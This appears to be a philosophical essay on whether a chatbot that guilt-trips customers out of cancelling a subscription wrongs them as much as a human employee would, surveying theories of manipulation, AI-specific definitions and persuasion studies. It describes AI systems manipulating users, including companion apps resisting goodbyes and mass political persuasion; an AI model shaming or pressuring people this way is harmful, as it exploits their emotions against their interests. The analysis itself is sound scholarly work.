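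The immediate change seems well supported, because ratings of acts that people had not discussed barely moved over the same few minutes. The lasting change is less certain, because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. By the follow-up, high ratings of undiscussed acts had also fallen, although Teng and colleagues argue that the chatbot's effect persisted independently of this drift.

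They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that people found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. This evidence is rather indirect, since you can realise that someone is trying to change your mind and still like them.

If the participants did miss the chatbot's influence, the definitions classify what it did to them differently. The influence would have been hidden, so it would fit Susser and colleagues' account. It involved little or no pressure. Whether it was trickery is debatable. The chatbot pretended to be neutral and chose its points to push in one direction, but many of them were relevant, such as the harm the wrongdoer could have foreseen or the pressure he was under.

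Each definition gives the same result for a human discussion leader with the same secret instructions. Teng and colleagues suggest that influence by AI may last longer than influence by people, because earlier research found that the effect of other people's opinions wears off within about three days. But this compares results from different experiments, and theirs had no human persuader.

### Autonomy and Buss's objections

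Process harm is easier to understand by comparison with a good process, which many philosophers take to be one in which people decide autonomously. Susser and colleagues think manipulation undermines autonomy by leading people towards ends they have not chosen and by making them act for reasons that are not authentically their own. Clara and Ruth both wanted to stop paying but kept paying. If a friend had asked either of them a week later why she kept paying, she might well have been unwilling to defend her reason.

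Some cases fit the explanation badly. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting on what she wants. She ends up more autonomous than she would have been otherwise. A defender of the explanation can reply that the teacher still reduced the student's autonomy for a while, which is why an honest recommendation would have been better.

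Sarah Buss, a philosopher who thinks the wrong of manipulation has relatively little to do with autonomy, raises two more general objections. The first is that manipulation leaves the target able to choose, and usually depends on her choosing. The company's script would have been pointless if Clara had had no decision to make, and she did make one. The usual reply is that autonomy can mean more than being able to choose. Someone with false beliefs about how to get what she wants can still choose, but she is less able to achieve the ends she has set herself. Pressure might also compromise her autonomy, even when it falls short of coercion.

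*Autonomy and online manipulation* claims, much as Buss does, that a person can be fully autonomous and still be a victim of manipulation. If that is right, only experiments can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. Experiments might find that chatbots reduce people's autonomy more or less than employees do. But that would be a difference in effect, and the parity argument compares acts with the same effects.

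Buss's second objection is that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation. She thinks much of it is harmless or even valuable, and her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation. A defender of the autonomy explanation can agree and say that manipulation is not wrong when an autonomous person would accept it.

Neither objection distinguishes the employee from the chatbot, since the cancellation case doesn't involve courtship. The second might distinguish humans from AI in other cases. Perhaps people accept some manipulation in courtship because of what they hope to share with the other person. A companion app that plays hard to get may be unable to offer that, in which case the reason for excusing a human suitor doesn't apply to the app. Some users would no doubt reply that they know what the app is and enjoy it anyway.

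### Gibert and the appeal to other rights

Sophie Gibert goes further than Buss, arguing in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) that making someone's reasoning worse is not wrong in itself. Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024) describes Gibert's examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters seem cheap by comparison and he pays more for them. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until he starts taking silly risks. Both targets reason worse than they otherwise would have, but Gibert's intuition is that neither has been wronged.

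Gibert instead proposes what she calls the Reductive View, on which manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it influences someone's practical reasoning in a way that infringes one of that person's other rights against interference. Simply giving the person more reasons does not count. In a summary on the German site Soziopolis, Gibert explains that people sometimes call these rights "autonomy rights", but that they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

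Parmer is not persuaded. Readers need not share Gibert's intuitions, since many people already have moral doubts about the tactics of salespeople and negotiators. And where a tactic is acceptable, the conventions of a competition may explain why. Taunting is accepted in basketball, for example, but playing on someone's pride could still be wrong by default. A customer who opens a chat window to cancel a Spanish course has not entered that kind of contest.

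Parmer also thinks that Gibert's appeal to rights is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. In one example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert explains the wrong by saying that Tom has a right not to be misled. It is also hard to see how a theory could include a right against being misled but not one against being manipulated.

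On the Reductive View, what matters in Ruth and Clara's case is which of their rights the company infringed. They may have had a right to leave on the agreed terms without harassment. If their study groups would not have minded, the company may also have infringed a right not to be misled. Either right would hold against the company whether a human or an AI answered the chat, so the view supports parity if these are the rights at stake.

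The Reductive View does leave room for a critic, who could propose a further right that only the chatbot infringed, such as a right that companies not use machines to manipulate their customers' feelings. But Parmer's complaint about Tom would apply here too. The critic would need some reason to believe in the right other than wanting to show that Clara's treatment was worse.

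## What the manipulator must intend or care about

In the cancellation case, whatever intention manipulation might require comes from the company's script. Suppose instead that the company provides no script and tells Dave, the employee, and the chatbot only to keep as many customers as they can. Each arrives at the same six messages. The effects on Ruth and Clara are the same as before, but now only Dave clearly set out to shame anybody.

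That difference could be decisive if manipulation, or its wrongness, depends on the manipulator's state of mind. Several philosophers think it does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their views. They disagree about which mental states a manipulator must have, and so about what a chatbot would need before it could manipulate anyone.

### Levers, ends and recklessness

Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". To the manipulator, a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it moves the target. Dave fits this description if he mentions the study group only because doing so works. But he might half believe that Ruth is letting her group down, so a chatbot that chose its messages only by how many customers they kept would fit the description even better.

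But Mills also thinks the manipulator knows that the reasons are bad, so the chatbot would need some way of telling good reasons from bad ones. In one sense, today's language models can do this. If you ask one whether a study group's disappointment is a good reason to keep paying for a course you don't want, it will probably give a sensible answer. It is much harder to establish that this ability affected the fifth message.

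Moti Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it leaves the target's rationality intact. In one of Gorin's examples, which Klenk (2024) retells in *Rethinking Manipulation*, a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most promising way to win. Another politician might give the same speech because she believed it. The same words can therefore be manipulative from one person and not from another, which complicates the parity argument even when both speakers are human. A defender can reply that the comparison should hold the motive fixed too, but must then explain what it would mean for a chatbot to have the first politician's motive. A chatbot can easily produce messages that fail to track reasons, but it is less clear that it can do so deliberately.

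On Massimo Renzo's account, manipulators use their target's agency instead of bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does something she has no good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Her deliberation then serves their ends. Renzo thinks this is true even when they manipulate her for her own good, because they still impose an end on her, namely that she should reach her goal.

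To manipulate in Renzo's sense, an AI system would need a goal to impose, enough understanding of how the customer deliberates to exploit it, and the intention that she reason badly. The goal is the easiest condition to meet. The chatbot's goal came from the company, but so did Dave's. The intention is more doubtful, because a system could try to keep customers without intending them to reason badly. But the same is probably true of many human manipulators. Dave wants Ruth to stay, and he would have been just as pleased if she had stayed for a good reason.

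Marcia Baron's account fits people like Dave. It requires only that manipulators aim to get another person to do what they want and that they be reckless about how they do it. Baron adds that they need not be aware of having this aim. In earlier work, Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how much one tries to influence others, by what means and for what ends. The opposite vice is trying too little to influence others, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop him.

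A chatbot that pressures every customer who tries to leave has a settled disposition, which is at least part of having a vice. But the vice Baron describes is a failure to judge well when and how to influence people, and a chatbot may not be exercising that kind of judgment at all. Recklessness raises a similar problem. A driver is reckless because he could and should have paid attention to a risk. A chatbot may not be capable of that, in which case it could be dangerous without being reckless, like a lorry rolling down a hill with nobody in it.

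Kate Manne weakens the mental requirement further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. In Manne's telling, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. If so, then even if a chatbot is not conscious, that alone does not rule out manipulation. However, the example works because readers credit Joan with hurt feelings and a wish she can't admit to, and these explain the presents. Something about the chatbot would have to play the same role and make guilt the purpose of its messages, not just a by-product.

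Shlomo Cohen's account requires the least of the manipulator. Cohen denies that any set of conditions is necessary and sufficient for manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, so influences count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble clear cases of it. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cluster. The features that make the metaphor apt include intending to influence someone in that way, getting into her head, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects on her, and departing from what one would expect in the situation.

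A chatbot with no intentions could still have enough of the other features to count as manipulative. Clara's chatbot plays on her fear of being a quitter and leaves her with a shame she didn't want. At most, its case is a slightly less clear example of manipulation than Dave's. That wouldn't make it less wrong, because Cohen doesn't think an influence is wrong for being manipulative. The feature about expectations also implies, oddly, that guilt trips from chatbots become somewhat less manipulative if people merely come to expect them.

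### Can a machine manipulate without meaning to?

The puzzle is older than chatbots. Companies often run A/B tests, which show visitors different versions of a web page and compare the results. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) discusses software that runs such a test and then installs the winning version automatically. The site's owner wants more sales and may never look closely at the winning version. If that version wears people down until they give up on cancelling, it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated them.

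One could answer that manipulation requires no intention, so the page manipulates them, or that it does require one, so nobody manipulates them. The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson illustrate the difficulty with both answers in a post for Cardiff University. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people things that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. It ends up showing users far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some viewers agree with the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The algorithm seems to have manipulated at least the second group, although the engineer had no idea this would happen.

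Not every influence that bypasses someone's reasoning is manipulation. Suppose Daniel, who is three months sober, notices someone at dinner who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The lookalike has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but has not manipulated him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Nyholm compromises by saying that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences. This keeps intention in the definition of manipulation while acknowledging that these influences resemble it. But it leaves open whether a manipulation-like guilt trip wrongs Clara as much as a manipulative one. If it does, she has no reason to care about the label, and otherwise someone has to explain what intention would have added to the wrong.

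Pepp and her co-authors would rather revise the concept. In their view, a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why it is there. The effect of the lookalike's face on Daniel does not explain why the lookalike has that face. The algorithm, however, shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The encyclopedia classifies this as the view that technologies manipulate "in a looser sense", but the four philosophers write that algorithms can literally manipulate people. If they are right, Dave and the chatbot did the same kind of thing.

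Whether the chatbot meets their definition depends on its history. If the company adjusted it until it kept more customers, the guilt trips are there because they work. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, language models can also learn manipulation by imitating the novels and web pages in their training data, which contain plenty of it. Suppose the chatbot produced the fifth message only because people in its training text talk that way to someone who is leaving. The message's effect on customers would then not explain why the chatbot sent it, unless we trace the explanation back to the people who first wrote such lines because they worked. Clara could not have told this chatbot from one adjusted to keep customers, and it would be strange if only one of them had manipulated her.

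Another answer is that an algorithm is manipulative, even if nobody designed it to be, when and because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it. This fits the owner of the A/B test well. But if two firms released identical chatbots, one after testing for every foreseeable problem and the other after no testing, only the second firm's guilt trips would count as manipulation. That is a sensible view about which firm to blame, but it is hard to believe that only the second firm's customers were manipulated.

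### Klenk's indifference view

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, avoids requiring an intention to trick or harm. According to the definition in Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, a manipulative action has two parts:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

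A rough test for manipulation is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the target. An honest adviser would have looked for another method. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Klenk originally called the manipulator's attitude carelessness but later preferred "indifference", because many manipulators plan very carefully. They are indifferent only to whether they help their target see her reasons.

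Another version of the account replaces the aim with a function, and so mentions no mental states. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and Klenk argues that it can have this function even if no person or group intended it. On this version, a "watch next" suggestion is manipulative if its function is to hold the viewer's attention rather than to show her a reason to watch.

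On this view, Dave and the chatbot both manipulated their customers, since the fifth message was meant to keep people paying regardless of their reasons. The words alone would not show this. In Klenk's example, "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. If Ruth had told Dave how much her study group meant to her, and he mentioned it only because he thought she had forgotten, the same message would not have been manipulative.

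Klenk acknowledges that his account is very broad. Many ordinary sales count as manipulative because the seller isn't trying to reveal reasons to the buyer, and so does much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he intends the concept to be morally neutral. So it doesn't follow from the account that Dave and the chatbot acted equally wrongly just because both manipulated someone.

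Klenk needs a separate explanation of when manipulation is wrong. He says it is wrong insofar as it violates norms that favour persuasion in a particular context. Lovers may legitimately manipulate each other, and parents should appeal to a child's reasons more as the child grows up. When an adult asks a company to cancel her subscription, the norm is presumably that she should get a straight answer, whether from a person or a program. So this explanation favours parity between human and AI manipulation, at least in what the company owes its customers.

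It is less clear that a chatbot can be indifferent in a way that deserves criticism. The sea is indifferent to swimmers in that the waves do not depend on whether anyone drowns. A lifeguard who sees a swimmer struggling and goes back to his phone is also indifferent, but we condemn him because he could have cared and should have. The function-based version of Klenk's account requires little more than a function and the sea's kind of indifference. But the word "indifferent" suggests the lifeguard's kind, as does "negligent", which Klenk also uses. If the chatbot cares about nothing, its guilt trip may still be manipulation, but it does not express the disregard for Clara that Dave's expressed for Ruth.

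Klenk at one point draws nearly the opposite conclusion from machines' limitations. He writes that most artificially intelligent machines can't comprehend causes, let alone reasons, so they may be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them. This would make even a chatbot's correct answer to "How do I cancel?" manipulative, which can't be right. The version of his account that relies on functions avoids the problem, because an answer can have the function of informing someone. His claim about what machines can comprehend is also out of date. He made it before ChatGPT, and current language models can set out in detail the reasons for and against keeping a subscription.

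That ability makes the chatbot a little more like the lifeguard than the sea is, since it could have given Clara relevant reasons. But culpable indifference also seems to require someone who ought to have cared, and the chatbot's ability to list reasons doesn't show that it meets this condition. Some people at the company certainly do. If they told a chatbot to keep customers and gave no thought to how it would do so, they were indifferent in the same way as the lifeguard.

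### Definitions written for AI

Researchers who want to detect or prevent manipulation by AI need definitions they can apply to a system without first settling whether it has a mind. Two of the best-known of these definitions treat intention very differently.

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and his colleagues at DeepMind define manipulation without requiring intent. In the summaries by Klenk and by Carroll and colleagues, a system's message is manipulative if the human's response benefits the system and the message worked by bypassing her rational deliberation, putting her in a faulty state of mind, or putting her under pressure. Elsewhere in the paper, Kenton and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems have intentions at all. They add that nobody knows how to define an AI system's intent mathematically, and that asking the system what it is trying to do would not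 be enough, because we would not know whether to trust the answer.

Their definition covers what the chatbot did to Clara, because she stayed out of unwarranted shame and her staying served the chatbot's goal. But it does not cover Meera's case, because she was unmoved and cancelled, which did not benefit the system. Like other accounts based only on effects, the definition has trouble accounting for failed attempts.

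Kenton and colleagues deliberately made the definition broad because they think a design that guards against more will be safer, but they concede that it may be too broad. For instance, it might count a story that plays on its readers' emotions as manipulation. Klenk objects that designers who work from such a definition will have too many requirements to meet and will lose sight of what manipulation is. But he also describes a debate about whether a definition should only fit the phenomenon or should be useful as well. The DeepMind definition could be good for testing chatbots, even if it sometimes flags harmless behavior, and still be a poor guide to whether the chatbot wronged Clara as much as Dave wronged Ruth.

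Carroll and colleagues don't offer a finished definition. They describe four things that a definition might include:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people in a certain way would have earned the system more reward during training.
- **Intent:** whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change her.
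- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves her worse off, which is hard to measure without deciding which changes in a person are bad.

They include intent because a system may have an incentive that it never acts on, or may do something manipulative once by chance while trying out different behaviours. In calling this intent, they make no claim about whether the system has a mind or any moral status. One proposal they discuss, from Henry Ashton, is that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The chatbot could have sent Clara a cancellation link, can register whether she stays, and has the goal of keeping her. The remaining condition, foresight, is harder to check. A model that wrote out a plan to make her feel she was letting her group down, and then carried it out, would fairly clearly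 meet it. Without such a plan, researchers have to examine the model's inner workings to infer what it expected, which is difficult.

An AI system can plausibly have an intention in this thin sense. It can even intend to make a customer feel ashamed so that she stays, which comes close to what Renzo requires. Whether this is enough for parity depends on why intention matters. A planning system qualifies if intention matters because it lets a manipulator target someone's weak points. But if it matters because Dave showed contempt for Ruth, planning without any attitude towards her is not enough.

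Carroll and colleagues are less persuasive about covertness, which they think is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while one who knows and doesn't accept it is being coerced. One of Gorin's cases, which Klenk quotes, seems to be neither. A man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his purpose, until she relapses. He has not persuaded her that she should drink, and she was free to refuse.

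### Who wronged Clara

If manipulation requires an intention or attitude that the chatbot lacked, then parity about acts is false, because Dave did something wrong to Ruth that the chatbot did not do to Clara. Clara may still have as much to complain about as Ruth, since someone other than the chatbot may have wronged her.

With the original script, that someone is the company. Ruth can complain about Dave as well, but it doesn't obviously follow that she suffered a greater wrong. Suppose one manager dictates a cruel letter to a secretary, who types it knowing what it says, and another manager dictates the same letter to a speech-recognition program. Each recipient has the same complaint against the manager who dictated the letter, and the first has a further, smaller complaint against the secretary. If five secretaries had worked on the letter, the recipient would have had more people to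 be angry with, but the letter would not have been crueller. Similarly, fewer people wronged Clara, but the company wronged her as much as it wronged Ruth.

Without the script, Clara's position is weaker. Dave chose to shame Ruth, while the company was at most careless about what its chatbot would say to Clara, and people usually think a deliberate injury is worse than a careless one that hurts just as much. This is the best argument that a chatbot's customer suffers a lesser wrong. But a company can reasonably expect an employee to have some scruples about how he keeps customers. If the company instructs a system that has none, it has to set the limits itself, so giving the same vague instruction may be more careless in Clara's case. Pepp and her co-authors similarly end their post by saying that companies owe their users appropriate precautions before they release a possible manipulator.

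The excuse of carelessness also runs out quickly. Once someone at the company has read a few dozen of the chatbot's conversations and left it running, the company knows how it is keeping its customers. Its part in what happens to the next Clara is then much closer to Dave's. (Whether there are cases in which nobody is to blame is a further question.)

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk separates behaving manipulatively from being a victim of manipulation, and focuses on the victim. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and suggests that Othello's jealousy would be wrong in just the same way. This is plausible, but the cyborg is a poor stand-in for a simple chatbot. Klenk models it on Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*, who feigns love for an engineer so that he will help her escape. Ava seems to have plans of her own. The example therefore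 suggests that it makes no difference whether the manipulator is a machine, but leaves open whether the manipulator's intentions matter.

In another of Klenk's variations, Othello gets the same false belief from a bad dream. That would be tragic, but he wouldn't have been manipulated. A chatbot that intends nothing falls somewhere between the cyborg and the dream. It seems closer to the cyborg, because nobody gives Othello the dream in order to profit from it, whereas the company used the chatbot to keep Clara paying and kept her £36.

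## Scale: the same tactic used on millions of people

Suppose the company's employees can handle 2,400 cancellation chats a day and its chatbot can handle 240,000, and that the six messages shame 5% of customers into staying, whoever sends them. The employees can then manipulate 120 people a day into staying, and the chatbot 12,000. If each of these customers pays another £36, as Ruth and Clara did, the company can earn £4,320 a day from the employees' chats and £432,000 from the chatbot's.

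None of this makes Clara's own treatment worse. She read the same messages as Ruth and lost the same amount of money. It might even comfort her to learn that 11,999 other people gave in on the same day. But the company has wronged far more people by using the chatbot. An aggravating feature is one that makes an already wrong act or practice more wrong. Scale is therefore an aggravating feature of the company's practice, but not, so far, of its treatment of any one person.

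The chatbot gives 11,880 more people a complaint against the company, and each complaint is as strong as Ruth's. That can make the practice worse even if, as a sceptic might argue, 12,000 small wrongs don't add up to a large one because nobody lost more than £36 and some self-respect.

A company that hired a hundred times as many employees would also manipulate 12,000 people a day, and that would be just as bad. Automation also adds victims only if it increases the total amount of manipulation. If a hundred companies that each handle 2,400 chats a day all switched to the same chatbot, the same 240,000 customers would get the same messages, and 12,000 would give in, as before.

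It probably does, because it is cheap. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan point out in *Can AI persuade us?* that influence campaigns used to need many people to write messages, distribute them and keep up fake online identities, and that AI can now do much of this work. Low costs also make weak tactics worth using. If the six messages worked on only one customer in a thousand, paying employees to send them would hardly be worthwhile, but the chatbot would still manipulate 240 people a day, twice as many as the employees do with a 5% success rate.

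Some philosophers think that an attempt this unlikely to succeed wrongs its victim less than one that is almost sure to succeed, because it shows less disrespect. If so, mass manipulation could wrong each victim less and still be worse as a practice. But it is hard to see why the one customer in a thousand on whom it works, and who feels as ashamed as Clara did, should have less to complain about.

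### Influence in one direction

Each customer's £36 is a separate loss, but in an election the effects on different people can cancel out or reinforce each other. Suppose 10,000 canvassers each persuade one person who would have stayed at home to vote for the canvasser's favourite of two parties. If each canvasser is equally likely to favour either party, and they choose independently, most of the new votes cancel out, and the margin between the parties typically shifts by about 100 votes (the standard deviation, √10,000). If one system persuades the same 10,000 people to vote for the same party, the margin shifts by 10,000 votes.

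The gap grows with the number of voters. With a million, the typical shift is 1,000 votes if the directions are random and a million if they all match. If just 51% go one way, the expected shift is 510,000 − 490,000 = 20,000 votes, twenty times the typical random shift. So a small bias shared across millions of conversations could affect an election more than a strong bias in a few of them.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, make a similar argument about hiring. They think a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces usually doesn't wrong the applicants she turns away, since they can apply to someone with different quirks. But more than a third of Fortune 100 companies use the same automated system to screen candidates. A quirk in such a system can shut the same person out of job after job, and Creel and Hellman consider that a moral problem even if each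 rejection alone is not.

The comparison isn't exact, because shaming a customer is already wrong when it happens once. In hiring, the harms also accumulate for one unlucky applicant, while in the election they affect the whole electorate, including people who never spoke to the system. But in both cases what matters is how the decisions or influences are related, and nobody could discover that by examining only one of them.

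People can also push in the same direction. Dave and his colleagues all follow the company's script, and a party's canvassers all ask for votes for the party. But AI may change the influence of ordinary conversation. People have usually got advice from friends, relatives and shop assistants who disagree with one another. If they ask a few AI models instead, any bias in a model will affect all its users, even if nobody planned it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) says that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more uniform.

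Net votes don't measure all the effects of manipulation. If two rival parties each used a system that won over 10,000 people, the result wouldn't change, but the parties might have manipulated 20,000 people between them. Some campaigns don't aim for a net shift. Hinds and colleagues describe a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. A campaign like that could leave the vote unchanged and still make the two sides more hostile to each other.

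### Control over the supply of arguments

McKenna worries about who would control all this influence. Nobody can think of every argument about taxation or vaccines on their own, so people depend on others to supply them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Ideally it contains the central arguments on every side, with the weaker ones in proportion.

AI could distort the supply of arguments because it produces in minutes what would take people much longer to write, and the quantity can make up for some loss of quality. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the leading models. Together, these facts could give those companies the power to decide which side of an issue the public mostly hears. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well.

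A company whose managers sincerely believe that taxes on the rich are too high could have its chatbot argue their side in a million conversations, openly and without tricks, using only arguments it would be reasonable to accept. Nobody would be manipulated, but a million people would hear one side at length. If this is objectionable, a practice can be wrong even when no single act within it is wrong. In *When Does Influence Become Manipulation?*, Yoldaş similarly argues that theories of manipulation need to look beyond influence between individuals to platforms and their economic incentives.

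McKenna's argument is weaker if the people who build a model don't decide what it argues for. Rival parties can use the same company's model to argue against each other. People can also run some models on their own computers and bypass the developer's safeguards. This gives more people the power to persuade, but it also makes a flood of bad arguments more likely.

Still, a developer decides how its model behaves by default for everyone who uses it, and deployers may never notice a slight bias. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI is concentrating authority in the companies that provide the models. The same worry would apply to one person who owned every newspaper in a country, even if humans wrote every article.

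### Harm to people outside the conversation

Ari Deller expects AI to become highly persuasive, and argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* that if it is not also reliably truthful, the fact that an argument seems convincing will be weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. This would affect anyone who learns from arguments. Philosophers call this kind of problem undercutting defeat, which means losing your reason to trust the evidence for a belief without gaining evidence that the belief is false. If you learn that your thermometer reads 39 degrees whatever your temperature, you lose your reason to think you have a fever, though you may still have one.

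Suppose Nadia hears 100 convincing arguments a year, all from people, and 80 of them have true conclusions. AI systems then add 900 equally convincing arguments a year, half of which have true conclusions. Of the 1,000 arguments she now hears each year, 530 (80 + 450) have true conclusions. If Nadia can't tell the arguments apart, believing a convincing argument from an honest friend now gives her a 53% chance of being right instead of 80%. The friend has done nothing wrong, and what she comes to believe may well be true, but she has less reason to believe it.

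The result depends on how truthful the AI systems are. If nine in ten of their arguments had true conclusions, the share would rise to (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89%, and Nadia would have more reason than before to trust a convincing argument. The evidence on this is mixed. One researcher, commenting on recent large experiments for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the techniques that made chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later.

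Telling people they are talking to an AI may not protect them much. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Knowing which arguments come from AI might help Nadia, but only if she then treats them with more suspicion.

Guilt trips could do similar damage. If customers learn that companies routinely invent reasons for them to feel guilty, they may start ignoring all such appeals. Ruth might then dismiss a sincere message from someone in her study group who would miss her, just as the fifth message deserved to be dismissed.

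AI could also affect what a society as a whole knows. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes a loop in which an AI system reports some news, other systems absorb and spread the report, and errors enter the sources that both people and machines rely on. McKenna considers a related worry, based on John Stuart Mill's view that people understand an opinion only if they know the case against it. If everyone relied on AI summaries, eventually nobody might understand the reasons behind common beliefs. McKenna finds this a bit alarmist, because it is unclear why people would stop arguing and investigating for themselves.

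A single misleading argument adds equally little to general distrust whether it comes from an AI system or a person, so this effect doesn't make the AI's argument worse. Human advertisers and propagandists have long added to that distrust. But people can often recognise an advert and discount it without doubting everything else they hear. AI arguments are harder to discount this way if they appear in search results, messages and ordinary conversation, where they look like anyone else's.

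### Chatbots and the mass media

Radio and television already reach millions of people, so chatbots may not give a propagandist much that is new. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which some participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot and others watched a video of a person arguing for the same position. In the second experiment, the videos were real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos.

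Experiments like these pay people to take part, but a real campaign first has to get voters' attention. Including that cost, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But traditional campaigns were much easier to expand, because a party can buy more television time, while few voters want to discuss university fees with its chatbot.

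The Spanish course company doesn't have this problem, because customers who want to cancel must open its chat window. Manipulation by a service people already use may therefore reach them more easily than political manipulation by a chatbot they have to seek out. If people also come to rely on AI systems for political information, that difference will shrink.

Newer chatbots have done better against adverts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four models from 2025. Conversations with them raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay state residents' lower college fees by about 20 percentage points on average, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for the chatbots and an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The second comparison is less certain because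 the advert failed to play and the researchers adapted a result from their earlier study.

These advantages are large, but much smaller than the tenfold advantage The Star reported for opinions of candidates. The chatbots also had more opportunity to persuade, since a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. A fairer test of the parity argument would have included a person with as much time to talk. But models have improved since 2025, so the results may understate what chatbots can do now.

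There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that people had used AI for political influence and fraud, but found little systematic evidence that this was widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. Only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people had widely shared the material. One likely reason is that distributing a message often costs more than writing it.

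The 1% figure could be too low, because it omits AI-written posts that pass as human. It also omits private conversations, including those with cancellation chatbots and companion apps. Bengio and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people see AI-generated content every day, that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that many companies are starting to use AI sales agents or put sponsored content into chats. If a companion app with a million users answered goodbyes manipulatively at the 37.4% rate that De Freitas and colleagues found, and each user said goodbye once a day, it would send about 374,000 manipulative replies daily without any propaganda campaign.

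Manipulation is also harder to counter in private conversations than in broadcasts. When a political party runs a misleading advert on television, its opponents can see it and reply, and journalists can check it. They can't easily do this with a million separate chats, each of which may be worded differently. Door-to-door canvassers and telephone salespeople also work in private, but it takes a lot of them to reach a million people.

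Scale therefore makes parity false for practices as they actually happen. Using a chatbot is worse wherever it manipulates many more people than the staff would have. Parity still holds for individual acts, since Clara's treatment was no worse than Ruth's. It also holds for practices in a narrower sense, because human manipulation would be just as bad if it had the same reach, coordination and effects. A government that controlled every radio station could come close to all three, and having humans read the bulletins would not excuse it.

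## Tirelessness: pressure and argument without fatigue

A cheap chatbot can also send more messages to the same person. Suppose Clara resists all six messages and cancels, but her subscription runs for another thirty days. The chatbot asks her every day to change her mind, and it answers any reply within a second. Dave could do the same to Ruth, but he has other customers and wants to go home in the evening, so he would probably give up within a week.

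Repetition can make a harmless message manipulative. Asking "Are you sure?" every day for a month is nagging, even though asking it once is polite. Someone who read only one of the thirty messages might see nothing wrong with it. A fair comparison between a human and an AI therefore has to cover the whole series of messages.

### The arithmetic of asking again

A tactic that almost always fails on a single attempt can still succeed more often than not if the sender keeps trying. Suppose each message has a 3% chance of making Clara give in, whatever has happened before. Her chance of resisting all thirty messages is then 0.97³⁰ ≈ 40%, so the chatbot has about a 60% chance of keeping her as a customer. If it stopped after six messages, its chance would be about 17%.

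This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful, partly because customers differ. If three in a hundred give in to the first message and the other 97 would never give in, a series of thirty messages succeeds with 3% of customers, the same as the first message alone.

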